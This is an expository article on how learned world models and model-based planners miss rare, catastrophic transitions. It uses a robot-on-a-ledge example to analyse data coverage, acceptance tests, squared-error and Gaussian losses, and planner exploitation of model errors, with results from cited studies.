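# Rare transitions in learned world models and model-based rollouts

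## Learned world models, imagined rollouts and rare transitions

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that takes a description of the current situation and a candidate action and predicts the next situation, often with a score for the step. Robots, game-playing programs and driving software use such models to test actions without carrying them out. Engineers fit the models to recorded experience, so the models are most likely to mispredict events that are rare in the recordings. Some of these events are disasters, and a planner that relies on the model may choose an action that causes one.

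### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, which for a robot might be the positions and speeds of its joints and of nearby objects. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is called a transition. The agent chooses its actions using a policy $\pi$, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

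The same action in the same state can have different results, and the transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field, consists of this distribution, the states, the actions, the rewards, a starting distribution and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return over all the runs it could produce. Because value is an average, a possible catastrophe lowers it only by the return that would be lost multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe.

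Real agents rarely observe the whole state; a camera shows the surface of a path but not the crack beneath it. Many models therefore compress the history of observations into a latent state, an internal description they use to make predictions. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

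### Fitting a model and rolling it out

Nobody hands the engineer $T$. The usual procedure is to record a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions and to fit an approximation $\hat T_\theta$, typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$, by maximum likelihood:

$$\theta \leftarrow \operatorname{argmax}_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat T_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\right].$$

Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under the model. Every recorded transition has equal weight, and the formula does not account for how much a wrong prediction would harm the agent's performance.

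A fitted model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can then use each prediction as the input for the next step, producing a sequence called an imagined rollout. An early mistake changes the input to every later prediction, and if the model never generates an event, the agent won't see it in any rollout, however many it draws.

World models serve three purposes. One is planning at decision time. In model-predictive control, a common method, the planner generates many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then the planner starts again from the resulting state.

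World models can also be used to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The policy may never use the model again after training, but it keeps what it learned there, including mistakes. This approach is attractive for robotics because, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, running a partially trained agent in the physical world is often unsafe.

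The remaining use is evaluation, in which a policy runs in the model instead of the real world and evaluators count its successes and accidents. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes work that ranks competing policies, or successive versions of one policy, entirely in imagined rollouts. Google DeepMind's robotics team points out in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that staging real scenes with broken glass, or plastic near a hot stove, can endanger the robot and the people around it. A hazard missing from an evaluation model causes harm indirectly, by making an unsafe policy look safe.

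### Four families of model

State-based ensembles consist of several separately trained networks that predict compact physical quantities such as positions and speeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which plans with such an ensemble at every step. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which uses an ensemble to train a policy on short imagined rollouts that start from states the agent actually visited.

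Dreamer works from images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model compresses what the agent sees into a latent state, and the policy learns only from rollouts of latent states. Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, can learn a task from a fixed set of recordings without further interaction with the environment.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a planner for board games and video games. MuZero predicts only the rewards, values and promising moves that its search uses, and its internal state need not resemble the environment's. The original version predicts exactly one result for each action in a given state.

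Video world models, such as the Veo simulator, generate future camera images, usually in response to actions. The self-driving company Waymo (2026) has one that also produces lidar (laser ranging) data, and shows it generating a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac. A model that can generate a tornado on request may still not generate tornadoes about as often as they happen. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a roadmap for the field, describes models that tend to favour high-probability courses of events and leaves outliers to a later generation of models.

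### The ledge

A small invented example will make the arithmetic concrete. A robot has to get across a building site. A shortcut along a ledge saves time worth 1 unit of reward, but once in 1,000 crossings the robot falls 10 metres, at a cost of 10,000 units. The detour gains 0 and is safe. Write $p = 0.001$ for the true probability of the fall and $q$ for the probability the model gives it. The true value of the shortcut is

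$$1 - 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = -9,$$

so the robot should take the detour. A planner that uses the model works out $1 - 10{,}000\,q$ instead.

| Model's probability of a fall, $q$ | Predicted value of the shortcut | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | shortcut |
| 1/20,000 | +0.5 | shortcut |
| 1/10,000 | 0 | tie |
| 1/2,000 | −4 | detour |
| 1/1,000 (the truth) | −9 | detour |

The choice flips at $q = 1/10{,}000$, or more generally at $q = g/L$ for a gain $g$ and a loss $L$. The model can therefore understate the risk almost tenfold and the robot will still choose the right route. But if the model leaves the fall out entirely, so that $q = 0$, raising the penalty for the fall to a million units changes nothing, because zero times any loss is zero. This model would still score very well on most measures of accuracy, since it predicts 999 crossings in 1,000 correctly.

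A model that gets the frequency of a rare transition right can still get its consequences wrong. Suppose the model has $q$ exactly right but predicts a stumble with a penalty of 5 units, when the real robot would fall 10 metres. The shortcut's estimated value is then $1 - 0.005 = 0.995$, so the robot still walks onto the ledge. Tail fidelity, which is how closely a model reproduces rare or extreme outcomes, therefore has to cover what happens in those outcomes as well as how often they occur.

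### Two kinds of rarity

"Rare transition" can mean two things, and they call for different remedies. If $d(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$, then the transition $(s,a,s')$ turns up at the rate

$$d(s,a) \times T(s' \mid s,a).$$

Either factor can be small. A fleet of robots that has crossed the ledge a million times will have logged about a thousand falls. The action is common and the bad outcome is rare, so there is ample data, but it is difficult to get a model to represent such a rare outcome. A robot that has always taken the detour has no recorded crossings, and fitting a better network to the same log will not supply the missing information about the ledge.

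Whether a rare transition is an unlikely outcome of an ordinary state or a likely outcome of a rarely visited one depends on what the state records. Suppose every fall happens because a particular stone has worked loose, which is the case on one crossing in 1,000. If the state records whether the stone is loose, the fall is a certain outcome of a rarely visited state; otherwise, it looks like an unlikely outcome of an ordinary one. A robot that can see whether the stone is loose can also cross only on the other 999 occasions, which an estimate of $q$ alone would not let it do.

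### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning. An engineer who knows that $p$ is exactly 0.001 still cannot say which crossing will end in a fall, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether $p$ is 0.001 or zero is epistemic. The loose stone shows that the distinction depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a model that tracks more variables may resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

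*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data will remove. In Young's counterexample, all the training data come from region A, where every label is a coin flip, while the label in region B equals a hidden bit about which data from A carry no information. No amount of data from A reduces the one bit of uncertainty about B, but a single observation in B removes it. If a fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from B and the labels there are somewhat noisy, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\eta$. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

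The robot that always takes the detour is in the latter position, since another million detours would teach it nothing about the ledge. Its case is worse than Young's because one safe crossing is almost no evidence against a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling. The robot would need thousands of crossings, including some falls, to learn the risk.

### Model exploitation

A planner looks for the highest predicted return, so it tends to choose actions whose returns the model overestimates. Model exploitation is this tendency of a planner or policy to end up with actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It makes the model's errors more damaging than if they fell on actions at random. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, describes the sign of exploitation as high returns in the model that do not carry over to the real environment. Ordinary optimisation can cause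 it without any intent. Rare hazards make it worse because a model that leaves out a disaster always overestimates the returns of actions that could lead to it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. A true transition distribution $T$ and a model $\hat T$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

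The policy that is better in reality is worse in the model. The ledge is an example of this, with $\pi$ as the detour, $\pi'$ as the shortcut and $q = 0$. The detour is better in reality ($0 > -9$), but the shortcut is better in the model ($1 > 0$).

The paper also proves that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. With finitely many states and actions, and every fixed policy allowed, the model reverses the order of some pair of policies unless it reproduces the true ranking completely or one of the two rankings rates all policies equally. The existence of a reversal is therefore weak evidence of danger. A more useful, graded definition counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. On the ledge the gaps are 9 and 1, so the reversal counts only at tolerances below 1, even though the robot loses 9.

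### Where the fall can go missing

Information about the fall can be lost at several stages between the building site and the robot's decision. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information goes wrong, and they warn that a collision alone is not enough to identify that stage.

A world model can fail to learn about falls because a log of a few hundred crossings may well contain none. Even if the log includes falls, the loss function, which training minimises, can lead the model to average them with safe crossings. A network that predicts the average landing point puts the robot 1 centimetre below the ledge, where it never ends up. Compression into the latent state may also remove a hairline crack that takes up a few pixels, and without the crack the model has no basis for telling a dangerous crossing from a safe one.

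Even a model that gives each crossing a fall probability of $q = 0.001$ can easily produce no falls in a small sample of rollouts. In 100 imagined crossings, the chance of seeing none is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. The planner can also miss the risk because it scores each plan by its most likely outcome, which for the shortcut is a safe arrival, or because it never simulates a plan that reaches the dangerous place. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a simulated cart with a wall far along its track. If the planner draws a fresh random push for every time step, the pushes largely cancel, the imagined cart stays near its start, and no candidate plan reaches the wall. The planner then ranks the plans in the same order whether or not its model includes the wall.

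## Checking whether the data and the acceptance test contain the rare event

A model can leave out the fall simply because its training data contain none. If each sample independently contains an event with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ samples all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

The chance of a fall on each crossing of the ledge is $r = 0.001$, so the probability that 1,000 recorded crossings contain no fall is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. An engineer who wants a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one fall needs about 3,000 crossings, and should expect only about three falls among them.

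The formula assumes that the samples are independent. If the stone stays either loose or firm for a whole afternoon, 1,000 crossings that afternoon provide little more information than one. Aguilar Martín gives the general version, in which $r_i$ is the probability that sample $i$ contains the event given that all earlier samples missed it. The probability that every sample misses the event is the product of the terms $(1-r_i)$, which can't be calculated from the overall event rate alone.

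### What no learner can recover

Suppose the robot records whether the stone is loose, and the log happens to contain no crossing with a loose stone. Two models agree except when the stone is loose, where one predicts a fall and the other a safe crossing. They make the same prediction for every recorded transition, so they get the same score on any test that compares predictions with the log, whichever learning method produced them.

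If the state does not record the stone, the wrong model fits the data better than the true one. A thousand safe crossings have probability 1 under a model with $q = 0$ and only 0.37 under the true model, so the maximum likelihood estimate is $q = 0$. A log without the event can still be used to put an upper confidence limit on the event's rate, but not to show that the rate is above zero.

The missing knowledge has to come from outside the log. An engineer can write into the specification that loose stones give way, or the learner may start with an assumption that supplies it. That assumption may be wrong, and nothing in the log can correct it.

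### Held-out tests have the same gap

Engineers usually test a model on data they kept out of training. If they split a single log that contains no falls, the test portion contains none either. Collecting new test data makes it more likely that the test includes a fall. With $N_{\text{train}}$ training samples and $N_{\text{test}}$ new ones, both sets miss the event with probability $(1-r)^{N_{\text{train}}+N_{\text{test}}}$, which is 13.5 per cent for 1,000 training crossings and 1,000 test crossings. But if the training set has already missed the fall, the new test set has a 37 per cent chance of missing it too.

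A model that predicts a fall wrongly may still pass a test that contains one if the test is scored by average error, because one wrong prediction in 1,000 barely changes the average. Low average error is therefore evidence of accuracy only for the kinds of transition in the test, and mostly for the common ones.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures the effect of such an omission in a board game. Its world models are programs that compute the next position, written by a language model from the rules and some sample games. The game had an added tie-break rule that decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the rule passed its acceptance test with 100 per cent accuracy and was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions its planner visited. The planner won 40.4 per cent of 4,800 games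 with this program, compared with 49.5 per cent with the correct one.

### A wall, a stop and sticky patches

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín's follow-up, moves from board games to simulated physics. Its simplest environment is the cart-and-wall example mentioned earlier. A small reward lies far to the left of the cart, and a larger one lies far to the right, behind the wall. A planner with the true model goes left and earns 17.77 over 80 steps. The faulty model is exact except that it has no wall. A planner using it drives the cart to the right until it hits the wall. The model keeps predicting that the cart will roll through, so the planner keeps pushing until the episode ends. This happened in every episode at every wall position.

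The acceptance test consisted of 40 runs with random actions. Moving the wall further away made it less likely that any of them would touch it:

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return when planning without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

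Leaving the wall out of the model loses nearly the whole return wherever the wall stands, but the chance that a test misses the omission ranges from negligible to 91 per cent, depending on the wall's position. With the wall at 8, the faulty model passed 67 per cent of 300 repeated tests, close to the 63 to 66 per cent expected from two estimates of the hit rate. Requiring closer agreement between model and reality did not help, because the model's error at the wall does not show up in a test that never touches it.

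The other two environments gave the same result. One is a pendulum with a hard stop that random swings seldom reach, because gravity keeps the pendulum near the bottom. With the stop at 1.4 radians, a planner whose model lacked it earned 0.12 instead of 20.08. The other is a flat field where two circular sticky patches lie between the start and a large reward. Planners whose model lacked the patches headed straight for the reward, got stuck at the edge of a patch and earned nothing.

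The harm from an omission also depends on the planner. With the same faulty models, the performance of a different search procedure, the cross-entropy method, barely dropped because its imagined plans seldom crossed the missing boundary. But the method had no information about the wall, and a search that fails to find a false distant reward can also fail to find a real one.

### When the data do contain the rule

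Aguilar Martín then had two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the models from 40 random runs and a description that omitted the hazard. For the cart with the wall at 8, 20 of 40 independent samples contained no contact with the wall. In all 20 cases, the resulting program omitted the wall, passed the test and left the cart stuck against the wall.

When the sample included contacts, the outcome depended on the shape of the hazard. For the wall and the pendulum stop, which can each be described by a single threshold, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In two of the six failures, they wrote rules that covered only narrow patches around the observed contacts, and the test rejected them. In the other four, they wrote the correct pendulum stop but invented a second one on the opposite side, where their samples contained no evidence for or against one.

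The language model recovered two-dimensional regions in 0 of 156 attempts, which included circular and square patches and a version with more guidance and three times the budget. The program often replaced a circle with a straight boundary. The circle samples often contained enough evidence to do better. An ordinary least-squares fit recovered the circle from 12 of 20 samples, and from all 20 once the contacts were spread more widely around its edge, but the language model still recovered none. When told the shape and centre, it worked out the radius in all 20 cases. An engineer who finds the rare event in the data therefore still has to check that the model has learned it. The 156 attempts were not independent, because they shared samples from 20 distinct sets of random runs. Newer language models may also do better.

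An acceptance test on 40 new runs caught some of the errors. Of the 650 programs that had passed on their own training runs, 40 failed it, and nearly all of these failed only at contacts with the hazard. Three of the four programs with an invented stop still passed because no test run reached it.

### Why a discontinuous rule can hide

A program can be exact everywhere except at one missing rule. Aguilar Martín proves that a sufficiently smooth model can't be wrong in such a confined way. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $\delta$ changes its output by at most $L\delta$. Suppose the true dynamics and the model both have constant $L$, and that they differ by $\eta$ at some state and action. Their difference can then change by at most $2L$ per unit of distance, so it stays above a tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a radius of

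$$\rho = \frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{2L}.$$

If state and action together have $n$ dimensions, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, this neighbourhood is a cube with sides of $2\rho$. The error then fills a volume of at least

$$\left(\frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{L}\right)^n,$$

less whatever the edge of the domain cuts off.

On the cart, a model without the wall is wrong by about 4.2 at the wall, and the cart's ordinary motion has $L = 1.27$. If two models both had this $L$ and differed by 4.2 at one point, they would differ by more than a tolerance of 0.01 everywhere within a radius of 1.65. Confining the disagreement to a radius of 0.01 would require an $L$ of about 210. The bound doesn't apply to the real wall, because the wall cuts the velocity to zero instantly and no finite $L$ describes that.

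The same trade-off appeared when the author fitted a linear model to the cart data. Without wall contacts in the data, the fit away from the wall was exact to about 14 decimal places. With four contacts among 3,200 transitions, the model's largest error away from the wall rose to 0.012, and it still predicted that the cart would pass through the wall.

The theorem has two limits. A neural network with a hard switch or a very steep response can still confine an error to a small region, as a program can. The test may also almost never visit a region, even one that is large in distance. For smooth models, 40 random runs establish with 95 per cent confidence that, near the cart's starting point, no pair with $L$ up to 5.77 could hide an error as large as the wall's. But only 1.9 per cent of the exploited planner's 1.3 million queries to its model fell in that region.

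The natural correction is to test the model in the states the planner visits. In a small hidden-information game built for the purpose, Aguilar Martín found no mismatches in 8,156 checks of a model that lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner produced four mismatches, enough to reject the model. One game was enough because the trusted planner always reached the faulty region and the error appeared every time. Most crossings of the ledge are safe, so a single crossing would probably not reveal the error. Directed searches for a model's failures can also find errors that random tests miss.

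All these environments are small, deterministic and built by one author to study this failure. Most of the models are programs, and the only neural network in the comparison had eight hidden units. The $(1-r)^N$ calculation and the proof apply more widely, but the experiments can't show how often large neural world models fail this way.

### What to log before training

Robot training data tend to contain few failures. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as dominated by successful demonstrations, and a survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), reports that teams frequently discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) measured how this affects policy evaluation with a world model for surgical robots. A version trained only on successes had an error of 0.325 in estimating policies' success rates, on the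 paper's measure, compared with 0.140 for a version also trained on failures.

A useful log gives the number of events and the number of attempts for each region of states and each action. "No falls" could describe 1,000 crossings in dry weather or 12 in the rain. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, 12 crossings would contain no fall 98.8 per cent of the time, so the rainy count gives almost no information about a risk that small. For each failure, the survey recommends recording what preceded it, when it began, its type and cause, how the robot and objects changed, and any attempt at recovery.

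The total number of failures is not enough either. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of failure data with the same number of failures per task. The gap between the model's scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with failures made by altering a successful demonstration, and 0.014 with failures from fresh runs of a policy. It is therefore worth logging whether the data contain both a success and a failure from the same starting point.

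The log should also record which policy version produced each transition, because the policy determines which hazards the data can contain. As the agent learns, its policy changes, and so does the share of hazards in the data. Many agents draw training batches from a replay buffer of past transitions. Suppose the robot makes 100,000 crossings with 100 falls, then learns to take the detour. After 900,000 detours, falls have dropped from 1 in 1,000 stored trips to 1 in 10,000. If the buffer holds only the latest million trips, another 100,000 detours displace all the crossings, including every fall.

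*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that the original version of Dreamer samples the buffer uniformly, which exposes it to this dilution. It also points out that old transitions remain valid for training a world model because the environment's dynamics do not depend on the policy. Deleting old falls therefore discards valid data unless the environment has changed.

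Deleting old data can nevertheless help. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that agents playing Atari games generally scored higher with data from recent policies. For agents with world models, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the benefit depends on whether old conditions come back. In a simulated running task, relative to a passive baseline, keeping only the newest data raised the return by 184 after permanent damage to the robot but lowered it by 126 when earlier dynamics recurred, as they would with a hazard that comes back each winter.

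In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that had no world model. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes, but repeated them once the examples had dropped out of the training data. The remedy was to store the states that came just before each catastrophe in a separate buffer. There were so few of these states that they could be kept permanently.

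## What squared error and a single Gaussian do to a rare outcome

Even if the log contains plenty of crossings, with falls in their true proportion of 1 in 1,000, the model may never predict a fall. Whether it does depends on the loss function and on whether the model's output can represent two outcomes.

### The mean and the median

The simplest dynamics model is deterministic, meaning that it returns a single next state for each state and action. Engineers commonly train it on squared error. Let $Y$ be the robot's height after a crossing, measured from the path, and let $c$ be the model's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

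$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-c)^2.$$

Only the last part depends on $c$, and it is zero at $c = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean, the average next state given the current state and action. On the ledge this is $0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times (-10) = -0.01$ metres, or 1 centimetre below the path.

Absolute error, $\mathbb{E}|Y-c|$, is smallest at the conditional median rather than the mean. Raising $c$ slightly increases the error for each outcome below $c$ and reduces it by the same amount for each outcome above, so the slope is $P(Y<c) - P(Y>c)$, which changes from negative to positive at the median. On the ledge, the median is exactly 0, and it stays 0 for any depth of drop as long as falls make up less than half of all crossings.

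Neither model ever generates a fall. If the reward function subtracts 10,000 for landing more than 2 metres down, both models still value the shortcut at +1. More training won't change this, because both predictions are already optimal for their loss. Accounting for the fall also barely lowers the squared error. Always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 0.1, and the best possible prediction lowers it to 0.0999.

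Averaging states causes no error in the predicted reward if the penalty is proportional to the depth of the fall. At 1,000 units per metre, the predicted fall of one centimetre carries a penalty of 10 units, and the shortcut's predicted reward is −9, which is correct. A network trained with squared error to predict the reward directly would also predict −9. The error comes from averaging states and then applying a penalty that has a threshold.

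Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, consider a fair coin toss between two futures. The mean, which minimises squared error, lies halfway between them and matches neither. They find the same fault in absolute error, since the halfway point minimises that too, but this holds only when the two futures are equally likely. When one is rare, the median is the other, safe future, so the prediction is valid and looks right nearly every time.

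In image models, squared error also gives little weight to small objects. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015) reports that its models had difficulty predicting the bullets in Space Invaders, because missing a few pixels produces only a small error signal.

### One Gaussian with a learned variance

In a common alternative, the network outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian, or bell curve, for each state and action. The networks in PETS do this. The loss for one recorded outcome $y$ is the negative log-likelihood,

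$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \text{constant},$$

and squared error is the special case in which the variance is fixed, as Chua and colleagues point out. Averaging this loss over the outcomes and setting its derivatives to zero gives a $\mu$ equal to their mean and a $\sigma^2$ equal to their variance. The best Gaussian matches those two numbers and nothing else about the outcomes.

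Suppose the robot's height after a crossing also has ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The total variance is then

$$0.1^2 + 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 10^2 \approx 0.11,$$

so the fitted standard deviation grows from 0.1 to about 0.33 metres. The real fall lies about 30 of these standard deviations from the mean, and the model's probability of a drop of 10 metres or more is about $10^{-199}$. The fall has become slight extra noise in every crossing. The model expects more than a third of crossings to end over 30 centimetres above or below the path, when in fact about 4 in 1,000 do.

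The planner's choice now depends on the depth at which the reward function starts to penalize a fall. If the penalty applies from 1 metre down, its probability under the Gaussian is 0.0014, slightly above the true value, and the robot takes the detour. If it applies from 2 metres down, the probability is about one in a billion and the robot takes the shortcut. Either threshold is a sensible way to detect a 10-metre fall, so the planner makes the right decision at 1 metre only by luck.

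*STORI* (2025), a benchmark of stochastic environments, calls for world models that capture both the variance of outcomes and their full range. The Gaussian in the ledge example has exactly the right variance but still leaves out the only outcome that matters. Predicted variance is also an unreliable warning sign away from the training data, where Chua and colleagues found that it could collapse to zero or explode. They therefore confined it to the range seen in training.

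### Does maximum likelihood drop rare events?

These calculations might suggest that likelihood training itself discards rare events. It does not, provided the model can represent both outcomes. Let the model output a probability $q$ of a fall, and let the log contain $k$ falls in $n$ crossings. The loss is

$$-k \log q - (n-k)\log(1-q),$$

which has its minimum at $q = k/n$, the observed frequency. If the log contains even one fall, $q = 0$ makes the loss infinite.

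A very small $q$, on the other hand, costs almost nothing. When falls have true probability $p$, the average extra loss per crossing is

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For $p = 0.001$:

| Model's probability of a fall, $q$ | Extra loss per crossing (nats) | Predicted value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (the truth) | 0 | −9 |
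| 1/2,000 | 0.0002 | −4 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0059 | +0.99 |
| 0 | infinite | +1 |

A model that understates the risk a thousandfold, and so sends the robot onto the ledge, loses only about 0.006 nats per crossing. If crossings make up 1 per cent of the recorded steps, the loss averages 0.00006 nats per step. Exact optimisation would still recover the correct risk, but several things in ordinary training can outweigh a difference this small.

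One is finite data. Over 1,000 crossings, the log-likelihood of the true rate exceeds that of $q = 1/10{,}000$ by 1.4 nats on average, or odds of only about 4 to 1. A log of 1,000 crossings may well contain no falls, and it has a 26 per cent chance of containing two or more, which would make the estimated rate at least double the true one.

Regularisation, a penalty on network complexity, can have the same effect. If treating the ledge like the rest of the path reduces the penalty by more than 0.006 nats per crossing, it also lowers the total loss.

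Networks usually produce a probability $q$ by computing an unbounded score, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the slope of the average loss with respect to that score is $q - p$. Once $q$ is close to zero, the slope is at most 0.001 in size. A network that first learns that steps along paths are safe then has only this small gradient to raise $q$ on the ledge, so an engineer who stops training when the overall loss levels off may stop before $q$ has risen.

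The single Gaussian fails for a different reason. The training signal is large, but no choice of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ produces two separate peaks. The Gaussian's average loss is about 1.2 nats per crossing higher than that of the true two-outcome distribution, some 200 times the extra loss from setting $q$ to one in a million.

Approximations to the likelihood can also matter. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses a task much like the ledge, called Wet-Chicken. A canoeist earns more closer to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over it. Near the edge, the distribution of the next position therefore has two peaks. The paper's network takes a random number as an extra input, so it can predict either result from the same state and action.

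Policies trained in this model scored −2.37 on average with the paper's recommended fitting method, where higher is better. Fitting the same kind of network with variational Bayes, a widely used approximation, gave −2.67, hardly better than the −2.71 from an ordinary network. A Gaussian process, a standard model for small datasets, gave −3.05. An output that can represent both results was therefore not enough. Canoeists near the edge commonly go over the waterfall, so the task gives little evidence of how either fitting method would treat a 1-in-1,000 event.

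### The average as the next input

In an imagined rollout, the averaged state becomes the next input. After one crossing, the squared-error model places the robot inside the stone, 1 centimetre below the surface of the ledge, and makes its next prediction from there. No recorded transition starts inside the stone, so the training data don't determine that prediction.

*A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this problem of unfamiliar inputs from the build-up of errors over a rollout. It addresses both by training on a weighted sum of the squared errors at several future steps. This helped most when the observations were noisy, while ordinary one-step training remained a strong baseline in deterministic settings. A model trained this way still predicts one state per step, so it can drift less but cannot represent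 both a safe crossing and a fall as possible outcomes.

Predicting an average state can also remove a hazard from the rest of the rollout. *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes an example from an Atari model trained with squared error. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost turns in a random direction when it reaches a junction. None of the possible turns is rare, but the model predicts their average, so the ghost blurs away within a few frames and the rollout continues without it.

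The consequences of missing a rare event may appear much later. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) describes a rollout of the submarine game Seaquest in which objects enter at random between steps 7 and 14. The model fails to predict them, and then mispredicts the rewards associated with them at steps 26 and 28.

Porcher and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where they could list every possible future. Two shapes bounce around a box, and at each wall a shape either rebounds normally or reverses its path, with equal probability. The average distance from a predicted future to the nearest valid one was 15.7 for a deterministic model and 4.35 for their stochastic one. On real driving video, the deterministic model's error also grew faster than the stochastic model's with each predicted frame. That comparison somewhat favors the stochastic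 model, because its score used only the closest of three predictions.

When the possible futures are equally likely, their average is visibly wrong. But a rare fall shifts the average by only a centimetre, so an engineer inspecting the rollout sees an ordinary crossing.

### Deterministic and Gaussian models in planning benchmarks

A serious objection is that planners often do just as well with deterministic models. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) used deterministic models for a simulated four-legged "ant" and a 20-joint humanoid robot, and compared them with ensembles of Gaussian networks. It found no consistent difference, with the Gaussian models slightly better on the humanoid and about the same on the ant.

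Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, compared deterministic and Gaussian networks on five simulated control tasks. Both solved four of the tasks with similar rewards. Both failed on the fifth, a humanoid, because the planner found actions that the model wrongly predicted would make the body float in mid-air. Chua and colleagues had earlier found that Gaussian networks did better than deterministic ones. Lutter and colleagues reproduced that advantage only when they trained the deterministic networks on one-step errors, and it disappeared when they trained them on errors several steps ahead.

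The usual reply, which the sources support, is that these tasks contain almost no randomness for a stochastic model to capture. Lutter and colleagues say that most such experiments use deterministic environments, which have no aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute the benefit of Gaussian models there partly to the wider predictions, which make the model harder to exploit. Byravan and colleagues simulate their robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that always computes the same next state from a given state and action. When Chua and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the actions, the Gaussian ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic models, but a single Gaussian suited that noise.

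The objection also compares two kinds of model that would both miss the fall. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021) shows what such a comparison can leave out. It uses Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent tries to swing upright, and gives the model either the raw angles or their sines and cosines. The raw angle of an upright link is either $\pi$ or $-\pi$, and a tiny movement can flip it from one to the other. The average of the two is 0, which is the angle of a link hanging straight down. Sines and cosines describe the same pendulum without the jump.

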